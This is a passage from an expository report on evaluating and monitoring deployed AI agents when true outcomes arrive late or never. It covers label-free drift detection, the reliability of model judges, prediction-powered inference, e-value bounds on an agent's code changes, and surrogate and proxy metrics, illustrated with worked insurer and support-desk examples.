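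| Comparing models | The models don't make the same new mistakes |
| Averaging confidence | Confidence still matches accuracy on the new work |
| Predicting errors | The new errors occur in the kinds of cases that the error estimator flags |

Some researchers claim their methods can track concept drift without labels, for example by counting the cases close to a model's decision boundary. Solozobov points out that these methods also assume the drift changes how the model behaves on its inputs. A fraudster who copies the pattern of ordinary payments can avoid causing this change.

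The proof doesn't show how often two such worlds occur. After a real court ruling, some customers would probably quote the judgment in their letters, and an analyst who read the letters could notice. Label-free monitoring depends on side effects like this, which a harmful change may not have.

### The experiment on card payments

Solozobov tested where this limit lies on 590,540 online card transactions from a public dataset, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, which also served as the reference period, and then monitored it for five more 30-day periods. The monitor combined changes in the inputs, the model's scores and the model's uncertainty with the age and completeness of the available labels into one score between 0 and 1.

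Since the dataset's real history contains no marked episodes of drift, Solozobov injected them.

| Injected change | Periods in which the monitor's score reacted |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three of the 52 inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs, plus altered fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, with the inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

The last row illustrates the two-worlds argument with numbers. By the final period, the relabelling had cut the recorded fraud rate to 0.2%, and the model's F1, a measure of fraud detection that runs from 0 to 1, had fallen to 0.008. Without the relabelling, it would have been 0.142. The monitor's signals had to be identical in both cases, because the relabelling changed none of the monitor's inputs. The relabelling also made fraud rarer overall, so this isn't pure concept drift.

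The perfect detection of input drift relied on a comparison with an undisturbed copy of the same data, which a live monitor doesn't have. Solozobov counted a reaction when the monitor's score differed by more than 0.05 from its score for the same period without the injected change. Even without injected drift, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five periods, mainly because the labels were getting older and less complete. The first period scored 0.65 with noise and the second scored 0.61 without it, so someone who saw only the combined score couldn't have told which of the two had drifted.

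The comparison of inputs alone gave a much clearer signal. Its PSI for the noisy data was between 12.9 and 15.1, far above the alarm threshold of 0.25, so a live monitor would have detected the noise. But in the first period the noise did not lower the model's F1, which was 0.179 with noise and 0.178 without it. This period counts as a successful detection in the experiment, but a team that cared only about the model's performance would call it a false alarm.

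Solozobov also simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without labels, in a calculation separate from the detection results. After 60 days, the score for the quality of the available evidence was 0.42 with no drift, 0.35 with input drift and 0.24 when the fraud labels had drifted. These figures depend on decay rates that Solozobov built into the simulation, so they don't measure how quickly a real monitor becomes unreliable.

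The study is a single-author preprint that uses one dataset with injected drift and doesn't test AI agents. It tests only three of the seven kinds of signal it proposes. Its zero result still applies to agents because the two-worlds argument holds for any system, but its detection rates don't, since an agent's text inputs and changing behaviour are very different from 52 columns of payment data.

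Evidence from real deployments would have to show that a monitor raised an alarm about live work and that later labels confirmed the alarm. Solozobov describes one project that comes closer to this, PRODEM, by Lebichot and colleagues (2025), which learns from Mastercard's data to predict when a fraud model is getting worse. It gives one reading a month, so an insurer that releases a new version of its agent every month would get only one reading per version from a similar monitor. Other researchers can't check PRODEM because they can't obtain the data.

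## How much can a few checked outputs or a noisy experiment tell?

A monitor without labels can't detect the court ruling from the previous section, but an adjuster who has heard of it would notice the errors after reading a few refused claims. Adjusters can't read everything, so many teams have people check a small sample while a model judge scores the rest. The judge's scores are inexpensive but partly wrong. An analyst can use the human checks to estimate the judge's error and correct its scores.

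### How a model judge scores an output

Suppose the insurer's agent also writes a letter explaining each of its 400 daily decisions, which comes to 10,000 letters in 25 working days. A letter passes if it explains the decision correctly and completely, which is a stricter standard than paying the right amount.

The judge receives instructions, the customer's claim and the letter, and returns a verdict. *Who Drifted* (2026) asks the judge for a whole number from 0 to 4 on each criterion. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks whether agents follow procedures, asks for a yes or no on whether every factual claim in an answer has support. It asks five times and takes the majority, because a model can give different verdicts on the same input.

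Judges given explicit criteria or a reference answer agree well with people. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, gives its judge explicit criteria, and the verdicts matched human annotations on 97 of 100 runs. Only one person annotated each run, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents' memory, the judge has a reference answer and was right in 92.7% of 300 cases.

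Agreement is lower on matters of taste or judgment. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's only 68.3% of the time. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.75 and 0.86 on two measures of an agent's final output, but 0.48 on whether its plan for validating its explanation was sound. The human annotators also agreed less on the plans.

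A poor judge can still have a high agreement rate if most verdicts are the same. In *AgentLTL*, the judge and a rule-based check agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. The judge marked 6.4% of the answers as supported and the rule marked 20.9%, so marking answers at random at those rates would have produced 75.4% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is 0.09.

The insurer's adjusters check 200 of the 10,000 letters, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

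| | Adjusters pass | Adjusters fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the adjusters on 176 letters, or 88%, which gives a kappa of 0.51. Yet it passes 20 of the 36 bad letters. If the insurer used it to screen letters, more than half of the bad ones would still reach customers.

### Errors that judges miss

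*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies judges of agents that handle transactions in live use. According to the paper, much research examines whether a judge ranks outputs as people do, but much less examines what the judge misses. The paper cites earlier work by Kamoi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and Claude detected far fewer of the real errors in language models' responses than people did.

Some errors don't appear in the material that the judge receives. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests this on a simulated support desk. Researchers inserted faults into correct runs, so they knew the right verdict for all 400 runs. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind.

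That looks like partial success, but the judge had the same request and reply for each faulty run as for the correct run it came from, so it flagged the correct runs just as often. The paper therefore recommends subtracting one rate from the other:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For these faults the result was zero. It rose to 0.69 when the judge was given every step but told to assess only the reply, and to 1.00 when the judge was told to check each step. The perfect score comes from a simple simulation with known faults. An insurer's judge that read the whole log might still fail to detect that the cost tool had returned the price of a cheaper floor.

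A judge can also share the agent's blind spots. *AgentLTL* used a judge from outside the set of models it tested, to avoid a model favouring its own work. This helps with bias, but models from two suppliers can both lack information about a recent ruling.

Even a careful comparison with experts may not reveal such gaps. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had three experts label 100 agent runs using exactly the information the judge had, without seeing its verdicts. This is a fair way to compare their judgment, but if the information leaves out something important, the experts and the judge can agree and all be wrong.

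### When the judge changes

If a supplier withdraws or updates the model behind a judge, the scores can change even though the agent's work hasn't. *Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) describes a system that merges several agents' calls to a language model to save money. By default, it stops merging or changes its method if the average judge score over the last ten runs falls below a floor, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 in most of the tests.

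Ray found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave scores about 0.17 lower than GPT-4o did on the same material. On one nearly identical pair of outputs, Opus gave 0.725 and GPT-4o about 0.90, so the choice of judge would decide whether the work passed. When each judge scored the same material seven times, Opus's scores typically varied by 0.012 and GPT-4o's by 0.032. The comparison used only three pairs of outputs, so the size of the gap may differ on other tasks.

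Adding 0.17 to every Opus score might not fix this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of 14,882 judge calls, finds that a new judge can change the general level of the scores, the direction of change on individual criteria, and how well the scores separate outputs, each independently of the others. It also finds that newer judges aren't predictably stricter or more lenient.

The paper recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of old cases before using it. For the insurer, these could be 100 letters from last year. If the new judge gives them lower scores but ranks them in the same order, the analyst can adjust for the difference. If the order has changed, the analyst should use the new judge to rescore the old work that later letters will be compared with. If the new judge's scores no longer separate good letters from bad ones, the insurer shouldn't use it.

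The same 100 letters can help detect when a supplier changes the judge without notice. Because the letters stay the same, a clear fall in their scores must come from the judge. *Who Drifted* studies this problem by replacing a judge with a smaller model and, separately, by telling the judge to give the top score only to flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt.

### Correcting the judge with human checks

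The judge passes 90% of the 10,000 letters. Because the sample is so large, the margin of sampling error is only 0.6 percentage points. But the judge's pass rate is eight points above the adjusters' 82% in their own sample, and scoring more letters won't reduce that bias.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human checks to estimate the bias and subtract it:

estimated pass rate = judge's pass rate on all letters − (judge's pass rate in the sample − people's pass rate in the sample)

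In the sample of 200, 10% of the letters were passed only by the judge and 2% only by the adjusters. Subtracting this eight-point difference from the judge's 90% pass rate on the full set gives an estimate of 82%. This matches the adjusters' pass rate on the sample because the judge happened to pass 90% of both the sample and the full set. If the judge had passed 92% of the sample, the sample would probably contain slightly too many good letters, and the method would put the estimate two points below the adjusters' pass rate.

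What the insurer gains is precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance of this estimate for pass-or-fail verdicts, which in simpler notation is

variance = p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n

Here p is the judge's pass rate, N the number of letters it scores, d the share on which it disagrees with people, b its bias and n the number of human checks. For the insurer,

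variance = 0.90 × 0.10 / 10,000 + (0.12 − 0.08²) / 200 = 0.000009 + 0.000568 = 0.000577

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 2.4 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 4.7 points. With the 200 human checks alone, the variance is 0.82 × 0.18 / 200 = 0.000738 and the margin is 5.3 points. Adjusters would have to check about 256 letters to reach a 4.7-point margin without the judge, so the 10,000 judge scores narrow the margin as much as about 56 extra human checks would.

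Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 checks. Scoring a million letters would lower the margin only from 4.71 to 4.67 points. A judge that agrees with people more often would lower it much more, as the middle row of the table shows. People pass 82% of the letters in every row.

| Only the judge passes | Only people pass | Margin with full correction | Margin with a tuned weight | Extra checks saved with a tuned weight |
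|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4.7 points | 4.5 points | 79 |
| 4% | 2% | 3.5 points | 3.3 points | 314 |
| 12% | 8% | 6.2 points | 5.1 points | 14 |

In the last row, the judge is so unreliable that the full correction gives a wider margin than the 5.3 points from human checks alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common remedy, PPI++, which gives the judge's scores less weight if they are less informative. The best weight is

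weight = covariance of the two verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's verdicts)

This is 0.68 for the insurer's original judge, and the margin falls to 4.5 points. In practice, an analyst estimates the weight from the same small sample, so the gain is slightly less certain than it looks in the table.

### Why the checks must be random and recent

Adjusters might prefer to read letters that the judge failed, since these contain more errors. Suppose they read 100 letters that the judge failed and 100 that it passed. They would pass about 20 of the letters the judge failed and 89 of those it passed, or 54% overall, although 82% of all letters are good. The analyst can recover the 82% by weighting each group by its share of all letters: 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 89% = 82%. This works because the adjusters chose letters at random within each group and the analyst knows the size of both groups.

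It wouldn't work if adjusters read whatever letters customers complained about, since nobody knows how likely each letter was to attract a complaint. The standard formula also fails if earlier results determine what people check next, as when an adjuster finds a bad letter about a slow leak and looks for others like it. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, most applications to AI evaluation assume that researchers choose cases without regard to earlier verdicts, though some newer methods relax this assumption.

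The sample must also be recent. After the court ruling, the adjusters would pass only 75% of the letters, because many cite an exclusion that no longer applies. The judge, which hasn't been updated to reflect the ruling, still passes 90%. An analyst who subtracts last month's bias of eight points will again report 82%. Only new checks show that the bias has grown to 15 points.

The insurer can spread 200 checks over the month by drawing eight letters at random each day. Even then, the difference between the two monthly estimates would have a margin of error of more than seven points, so the fall from 82% to 75% could be due to chance.

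The corrected figure estimates what the adjusters would say, which may differ from the final outcome. In the kitchen floor case, the insurer stood by its decision on appeal, but the ombudsman overturned it. If adjusters misread a policy the same way every time, more checks will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

Human checks also vary from person to person. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of 931 agent runs and marked each as a success or failure. Two annotators of the same run agreed 88.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. METR's maintainers likewise rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. The insurer would need to know how often an expert's early verdict matches what happens later, and neither comparison measures that.

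### Raising an alarm from corrected scores

A monthly estimate leaves the analyst to decide when a fall is large enough to act on. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turn prediction-powered inference into a monitor with an alarm rule. It follows the running risk, which is the average error rate over all steps since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when

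lower bound on the running risk > upper bound on the normal risk + tolerance

Suppose the upper bound on an agent's normal error rate is 5% and the insurer tolerates two more percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm once there is strong enough evidence that the average error rate since the start is above 7%.

The lower bound is valid at every step at once, like the running score in the sequential test, so daily checks don't add false alarms. If the bound on the normal risk fails with probability at most δ₁ and the bound on the running risk fails with probability at most δ₂, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This guarantee requires the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step to come at random from the same stream of work. It holds whatever the quality of the judge, because the human labels correct the judge's bias.

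The main experiments used a limit of 25% on the total false-alarm probability, which is high for a monitor that might lead a firm to withdraw its agent. A stricter limit would delay the alarms.

One experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that was not acting as an agent, as it answered benchmark questions. A second model answered the same questions, and the monitor used its answers as substitute labels. At each step the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 without. The researchers introduced harder questions from step 200, and the running risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, while a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 530.

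Better substitute labels led to earlier alarms. The table shows the average step at which the alarm was raised for several labelling models, both with a fixed weight of 1 on their answers and with a weight that the monitor adjusted from recent data.

| Labelling model | Alarm with fixed weight | Alarm with adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
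| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

Each step used one true label. After the change at step 200, the best combination needed about 250 true labels, compared with about 330 for the monitor without a second model. The weakest model with a fixed weight saved almost no labels.

Zhang and colleagues explain why a poor labelling model can even delay the alarm. With only true labels, the estimate for each step lies between 0 and 1. A correction at full weight widens this range to between −1 and 2, and the bound has to allow for that. The labelling model therefore helps only if it reduces the variance enough to offset the wider range.

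In a separate test on increasingly noisy images, the running risk passed the permitted level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels after deployment raised no alarm during the test.

The running average makes the monitor slow to detect a rise in errors after a long period with few errors. Suppose the agent makes errors on 5% of claims for 100 days and then on 8%. The running average reaches 7% only after another 200 days, even if adjusters check every claim. The insurer could restart the average with each new version of the agent, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

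The monitor also needs at least one true label at every step. If the insurer used final outcomes, which take 90 days to arrive, the monitor would process each step 90 days late. It can react quickly only if people check some of the work as it is done.

### When nobody ever observes the right answer

Some decisions never get a true label. Suppose the insurer lets an agent redesign its online claim form so that more customers finish it. A change is right if it raises the share who finish, but nobody can observe that share for all possible customers. An adjuster can't tell whether a change will do this by looking at the form, and a model judge can only guess. The insurer can show the old form to some customers and the new one to others, but the estimated difference will be noisy.

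*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) uses e-values from experiments of this kind to estimate how many of an agent's decisions were right. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if a given claim is true, so a large value is evidence against the claim. The running score in the sequential test was an e-value.

Each decision gets two scores, both starting at 1. The first tests the claim that the change was wrong, and the second tests the claim that it was right. A large score is evidence against the claim it tests, so a large first score supports the change. For a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a customer finished the form, the insurer can compare customers in pairs, one with each form, and update each score by multiplication after each pair.

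| Result for the pair | Score for the change | Score against the change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the customer with the new form finishes | × 1.44 | × 0.64 |
| Only the customer with the old form finishes | × 0.64 | × 1.44 |
| Both finish, or neither does | × 0.96 | × 0.96 |

These factors come from one of the paper's formulas, with finishing rates of 60% and 40% as the two reference values. Suppose that in 35 of 100 pairs only the customer with the new form finishes, in 15 only the customer with the old form does, and the other 50 are ties. The score for the change is then 1.44³⁵ × 0.64¹⁵ × 0.96⁵⁰, or about 56, and the score against it is almost zero. If each form had won 25 pairs, both scores would be about 0.02 and the experiment would be inconclusive.

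The scores for all decisions together give bounds on the share of right ones. In a simple version of the method, with M decisions and a constant λ between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes in advance,

upper bound = (1/M) × sum of max(0, (1 − λ × score against) / (1 − λ))

lower bound = (1/M) × sum of min(1, λ × (score for − 1) / (1 − λ))

Suppose the agent has made ten changes to the form, and λ is 0.1. Three changes have a score of 56 in favor and almost zero against. Two others have these scores reversed. Experiments on the other five have just begun, so all their scores are still 1.

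| Changes | Each adds to the upper sum | Each adds to the lower sum |
|---|---|---|
| Three with strong evidence for them | 1.11 | 1 |
| Two with strong evidence against them | 0 | −0.11 |
| Five with no evidence yet | 1 | 0 |

The sums are 8.33 and 2.78, so the estimated share of right changes lies between 28% and 83%. Simple counting would give 30% to 80%, which the method widens slightly because strong evidence is occasionally misleading. The range is wide because the five open experiments could go either way. Cho and colleagues prove that, with the best choice of weights, bounds of this type can be made arbitrarily close to the tightest that the data allow.

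The bounds hold only on average over many repetitions, so in a single case the true share can lie outside them. For a stronger guarantee, the analyst can calculate a 90% confidence set. In the simplest version, the analyst goes through every possible pattern of right and wrong decisions, averages the scores that count against each pattern, and rules out any pattern with an average of 10 or more.

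If one of the three apparently good changes was wrong, its score of 56 contributes 5.6 to the average of ten, which isn't enough to rule the pattern out. If two were wrong, they contribute 11.2, which is enough. The same reasoning applies to the two apparently bad changes. The confidence set therefore runs from 20% to 90%.

Estimating how many of an agent's decisions were right is harder when the agent reacts to its own experiments. In an example from Cho and colleagues, an agent makes a good change, gets a misleading bad result and responds with a harmful fix. A method that weights the evidence separately for each pattern then misses the true number of right decisions 14.5% of the time, although its limit is 10%. Using the same weights for every pattern lowers the rate to 4.5%.

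### A hundred attempts to speed up NetworkX

Cho and colleagues tested their method on NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. They ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 separately, for 50 sessions each. In every session, they gave the agent the current code, including its own earlier changes, and asked it for one small change to make the code faster. The agent also had to run the library's tests to check that the software still behaved as before.

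To measure a change, the researchers generated a random network that the agent had never seen and timed the old and new code on it, one immediately after the other. They repeated this with 10 to 150 networks for each change and stopped early if either score reached 100. They also confirmed that both versions produced the same output.

The number of changes that count as improvements depends on the minimum speed-up required. With a minimum of 5%, the estimated lower bound for Opus was about 15% of its changes, or seven or eight out of 50, while the upper bound for Haiku was 11%, or five or six out of 50. For both agents, the 90% confidence sets excluded zero even with a minimum of 10%, so each had probably made some substantial improvements.

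The gap between 15% and 11% favours Opus, but both figures are bounds that hold only on average, and each model went through the series of changes only once. Cho and colleagues call the experiment a case study rather than a rigorous comparison. Both agents finished all their sessions before the researchers measured anything, so the experiment didn't test an agent that reacts to its own results.

The method works for NetworkX because running time is easy to measure and the researchers could run both versions on the same network. A goal can have several parts, such as more finished forms without more software crashes, but each part must be measurable, and every change needs its own experiment. The insurer could test its claim form this way, but not whether $1,900 was a fair settlement, because measuring the customer's behaviour wouldn't show what the policy required. The insurer could also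 measure whether more customers renew their policies, but with annual policies each experiment would take up to a year.

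## Which early measures can stand in for a late outcome?

An insurer that can't wait a year for renewals needs a proxy. The main requirement is that when a new version of an agent replaces an old one, the proxy changes the way the outcome later changes. Teams often know only that the proxy and the outcome are correlated across individual cases, which isn't enough to show that the proxy meets this requirement.

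Suppose version A of a company's support agent handles 1,000 tickets and version B handles 1,000 similar ones. The company can't yet tell which problems each version solved, so it counts the tickets that close without a reply from the customer.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed without a reply | 600 | 750 |
| Solved among these | 540 (90%) | 525 (70%) |
| Other tickets | 400 | 250 |
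| Solved among these | 320 (80%) | 200 (80%) |
| Proxy: share closed without a reply | 60% | 75% |
| Outcome: share solved | 86% | 72.5% |

The proxy rises by 15 percentage points while the share of solved tickets falls by 13.5. This could happen if version B writes long, confident answers that make customers give up, so that more of them go silent with their problems unsolved. An analyst couldn't have predicted this from version A's records, which gave a reason to trust the proxy because the agent had solved 90% of the silent customers' problems and only 80% of the others'.

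### Prentice's criterion

Clinical trials have the same difficulty when the true endpoint, such as the onset of a disease, takes years to appear. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion, under which an early measure is a surrogate only if it gives a valid test of whether the treatment has any effect on the true endpoint.

Analysts apply the criterion by checking a set of conditions, which Molenberghs (2023) writes in symbols in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. For the support tickets, Z is the version of the agent, S is whether the ticket closed without a reply, and T is whether the agent solved the problem.

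| Condition | In symbols | Support tickets |
|---|---|---|
| The version affects the outcome | P(T given Z) ≠ P(T) | Holds: 86% against 72.5% |
| The version affects the proxy | P(S given Z) ≠ P(S) | Holds: 60% against 75% |
| The proxy is related to the outcome | P(T given S) ≠ P(T) | Holds within version A, but almost vanishes when the analyst pools both versions |
| Given the proxy, the version adds nothing | P(T given S and Z) = P(T given S) | Fails: 90% of silent tickets solved against 70% |

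The last condition is the hardest to meet, and the ticket proxy fails it. To check it, the team has to wait for outcomes from both versions, which the proxy was meant to avoid, and it needs many of them. If staff investigated 50 silent tickets from each version and found 90% and 80% solved, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, so a sample of that size can easily miss a serious failure.

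Molenberghs (2002) acknowledges that the conditions are hard to verify and adds that they are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for yes-or-no endpoints. Whether a ticket was solved is a yes-or-no endpoint, but the number of dollars by which an insurer underpays a customer is not.

### The surrogate index

One early measure seldom captures everything a new version does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into a prediction of the late outcome. The analyst takes past cases with complete outcomes and estimates

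index(s, x) = average outcome of past cases with early measures s and background x

where x is whatever the analyst knew about a case before the agent began. The analyst then calculates the index for every new case and compares the versions:

estimated effect = average index under version B − average index under version A

Athey and colleagues applied this to a job-training experiment in California and showed that employment in the first six quarters could have predicted the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than those from the long-term data.

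*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method:

- Unconfoundedness: among cases with the same background, which version handles a case has nothing to do with how the case would turn out. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: the version tells the analyst nothing more about the outcome once the early measures and the background are known. This is Prentice's demanding condition again.
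- Comparability: new cases with given early measures and background turn out as past ones did.

In the ticket example, an index based on version A's records gives 0.90 to a silent ticket and 0.80 to any other. Its average is 0.86 for version A and 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.875 for version B. The estimated effect is a gain of 1.5 percentage points, but the true effect is a loss of 13.5.

The estimate also looks very precise, because the index takes only two values, 90% and 80%, which are close together. If the analyst treats those values as known, the 95% margin with 1,000 tickets per version is 0.4 points. The margin for the actual outcomes would be 3.5 points, about nine times wider. With the narrower margin, an analyst would report a clear improvement.

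Adding more early measures makes the surrogacy assumption easier to believe, because together they capture more of what the new version changed. But it doesn't remove confounding from hidden causes that affect both the early measures and the late outcome. For example, customers with easy questions are more likely to stop replying and to get a right answer, so the ease of their questions explains part of the link between silence and success in past records. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such confounding can make an index overstate the long-term effect, even when the whole effect passes through the early measures. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, early engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

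Tests of the index against real outcomes have had mixed results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the effect estimated from the index with the effect estimated from actual revenue over 18 months, and found no detectable difference after the first month. Targeting customers with the index also worked better than targeting them directly on revenue from the first one to six months, which did not detectably improve on existing practice. But in a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

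### What past changes can teach

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) include the Pandora result in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, their report on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard case is a change to a ranking algorithm, where a seven-day test has to predict the number of daily users six months later. They suggest that changes to a chatbot's model or instructions may raise a similar problem, but their evidence comes from online platforms rather than AI agents.

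The participants mostly agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between the short and the long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studied 200 experiments at Netflix and found that a decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. It concludes that faster testing is probably worth the loss in reliability.

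Reversals do occur, though, and the participants named content quality as one area where they are more common. Sigerson and colleagues collect several cases.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms, such as one against clickbait, from a group's ranking | Higher activity after one month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
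| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | More effort spent on refining searches | Fewer return visits |

This exception makes the result less reassuring for anyone who runs an agent, because many new versions of an agent change the quality of its answers. Customers of a poor support agent resemble Bing's users in that they write more messages this week but fewer next year.

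The workshop's favourite proxy was the autosurrogate, which is the early value of the late outcome itself, such as the number of upheld complaints after 30 days in place of the final number. Participants said that elaborate indices often perform no better, and that managers distrust an index when nobody can explain why it moved. An autosurrogate works less well for rare events such as travel bookings. Like any early count, the insurer's 30-day figure may also rise only because complaints have started to arrive faster.

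An analyst can choose between candidate proxies by comparing how past changes to the agent affected each proxy with how they affected the outcome. A simple regression of one set of effects on the other is misleading if the same customers supply both measurements, because a version that happened to receive easy tickets will look good on both even if the agent did not improve.

Sigerson and colleagues suggest exposing this error with placebo experiments, in which the analyst shuffles the labels for which customers had the new version. This removes any real effect, but the two measures still appear related. One remedy is to split each experiment at random into two halves, which share the real effect but not the same chance variation, and to estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other.

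A proxy must also be sensitive enough to show a change. If sampling error is independent of the real effects, the correlation between the measured change in a proxy and the true change in the outcome is

usefulness = r × √( V / (V + E) )

r is the correlation between true changes in the proxy and in the outcome across past versions, V is the variance of those proxy changes, and E is the variance of the sampling error. Suppose that true changes in both proxies below have a standard deviation of five points, that about 60% of tickets close silently, and that staff pass about 80%.

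| Proxy | r | Tickets counted per version | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed without a reply | 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| Staff verdict on a random sample | 0.9 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Staff verdict on a random sample | 0.9 | 50 | 0.48 |
| Staff verdict on a random sample | 0.9 | 200 | 0.70 |

With 20 checks per version, the weakly related proxy is slightly more useful than the staff verdicts because it is far less noisy, but with 50 or more checks, the staff verdicts are more useful. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) develops a method that uses earlier tests to find the best weighted combination of several proxies. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) combines the proxy with the true outcome, and gives the proxy more weight if effects on it have tracked effects on the outcome in past experiments. A monitoring team could use the same idea to shift weight from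 the proxy to the outcome as labels for a version come in.

All of this requires many completed comparisons, which few organisations have. An index learned only from experiments needs at least as many long experiments as it has components. Findings from one kind of change also may not apply to another. One workshop participant described a link between users' activity on day 7 and on day 60. A team that sent everyone a notification every seven days would raise activity on day 7, but not through the cause that had made it a useful predictor of activity on day 60. The same can happen when a proxy is used as a training reward.

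### Ratings, silence and other signals from users

Users' ratings are the most direct early signal of what people think of an agent's work, but few users may leave one, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose version A solves 860 of 1,000 customers' tickets, 5% of the customers with a solved problem leave a positive rating, and 15% of the others leave a negative one. The company receives 43 positive and 21 negative ratings, so 67% of the ratings are positive, although the agent solved 86% of the tickets. If the analyst assumes nothing about the 936 customers who didn't answer, the satisfied share could be anywhere from 4% to 98%.

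A constant bias would matter less, because comparing versions could still show which one is better. But version B might end its letters with a friendlier request for feedback, so that 12% of the customers with a solved problem respond. It would then receive 87 positive and 41 negative ratings, or 68% positive. The rating would rise slightly even though the share of solved tickets had fallen to 72.5%. A courteous letter may also please a customer the insurer has underpaid.

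Silence is attractive to vendors as a measure because it covers nearly everyone. Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent for customer service, and charges $0.99 for each resolution. According to its help page, Intercom counts a resolution if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second kind an assumed resolution.

The rule partly protects against false successes. Intercom doesn't count a resolution if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer ignored. It also deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, and doesn't charge when Fin detects frustration and hands the case to a person. But according to the page, Intercom does count an assumed resolution when a frustrated customer reads the answer and leaves. It might also count one when a customer gives up and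 telephones instead.

A conversation can also still count as a resolution if a staff member joins after Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help. Fin would therefore be credited with a success even if the staff member corrected a wrong answer before the customer objected. Intercom had told its own customers otherwise at an event in May 2025, and corrected this after one of them complained, in a forum thread, bosbeest's *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025).

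Intercom's glossary defines an *Autonomous Resolution* more strictly, requiring the agent to complete the request without human help and confirm the resolution with the customer. Intercom advertises an average resolution rate of 67% across more than 7,000 teams and reports that the rate has risen every month. If the rate follows the billing rule, it could rise because Fin solves more problems or because more customers give up. Counting silence as a resolution may work for billing, but monitoring requires distinguishing between these two causes.

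Acceptance, such as an engineer merging an agent's code or an adjuster approving its letter, usually comes before the work has had any effect, and reviewers accept more when they are hurried. A lower escalation rate is also ambiguous. If version B escalates 3% of its tickets instead of 5%, it may be able to solve more of them, or it may have become worse at detecting the ones it can't.

Repeat contact is probably the best of these signals for support work, because a customer has had time to find out whether the answer worked. If half of the customers with an unsolved problem write again within 14 days, version A produces 70 repeat contacts per 1,000 tickets and version B about 138, which correctly reflects that version B leaves more problems unsolved. The proxy fails if the company also makes its contact form harder to find. If only a quarter of version B's customers with an unsolved problem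 then write again, its repeat contacts drop to 69 and the two versions look alike.

Some firms also track whether people keep using an agent. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), Microsoft defines a habitual user of its Copilot assistant as someone active in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. Young proposes more detailed stages, from noticing a tool to building it into daily work, with thresholds that software can calculate from usage logs. The thresholds correctly separated simulated groups of users, but Young says nobody has yet validated them against real outcomes. Staff may also keep using an agent because their manager expects it.

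### Research ideas that lost their advantage

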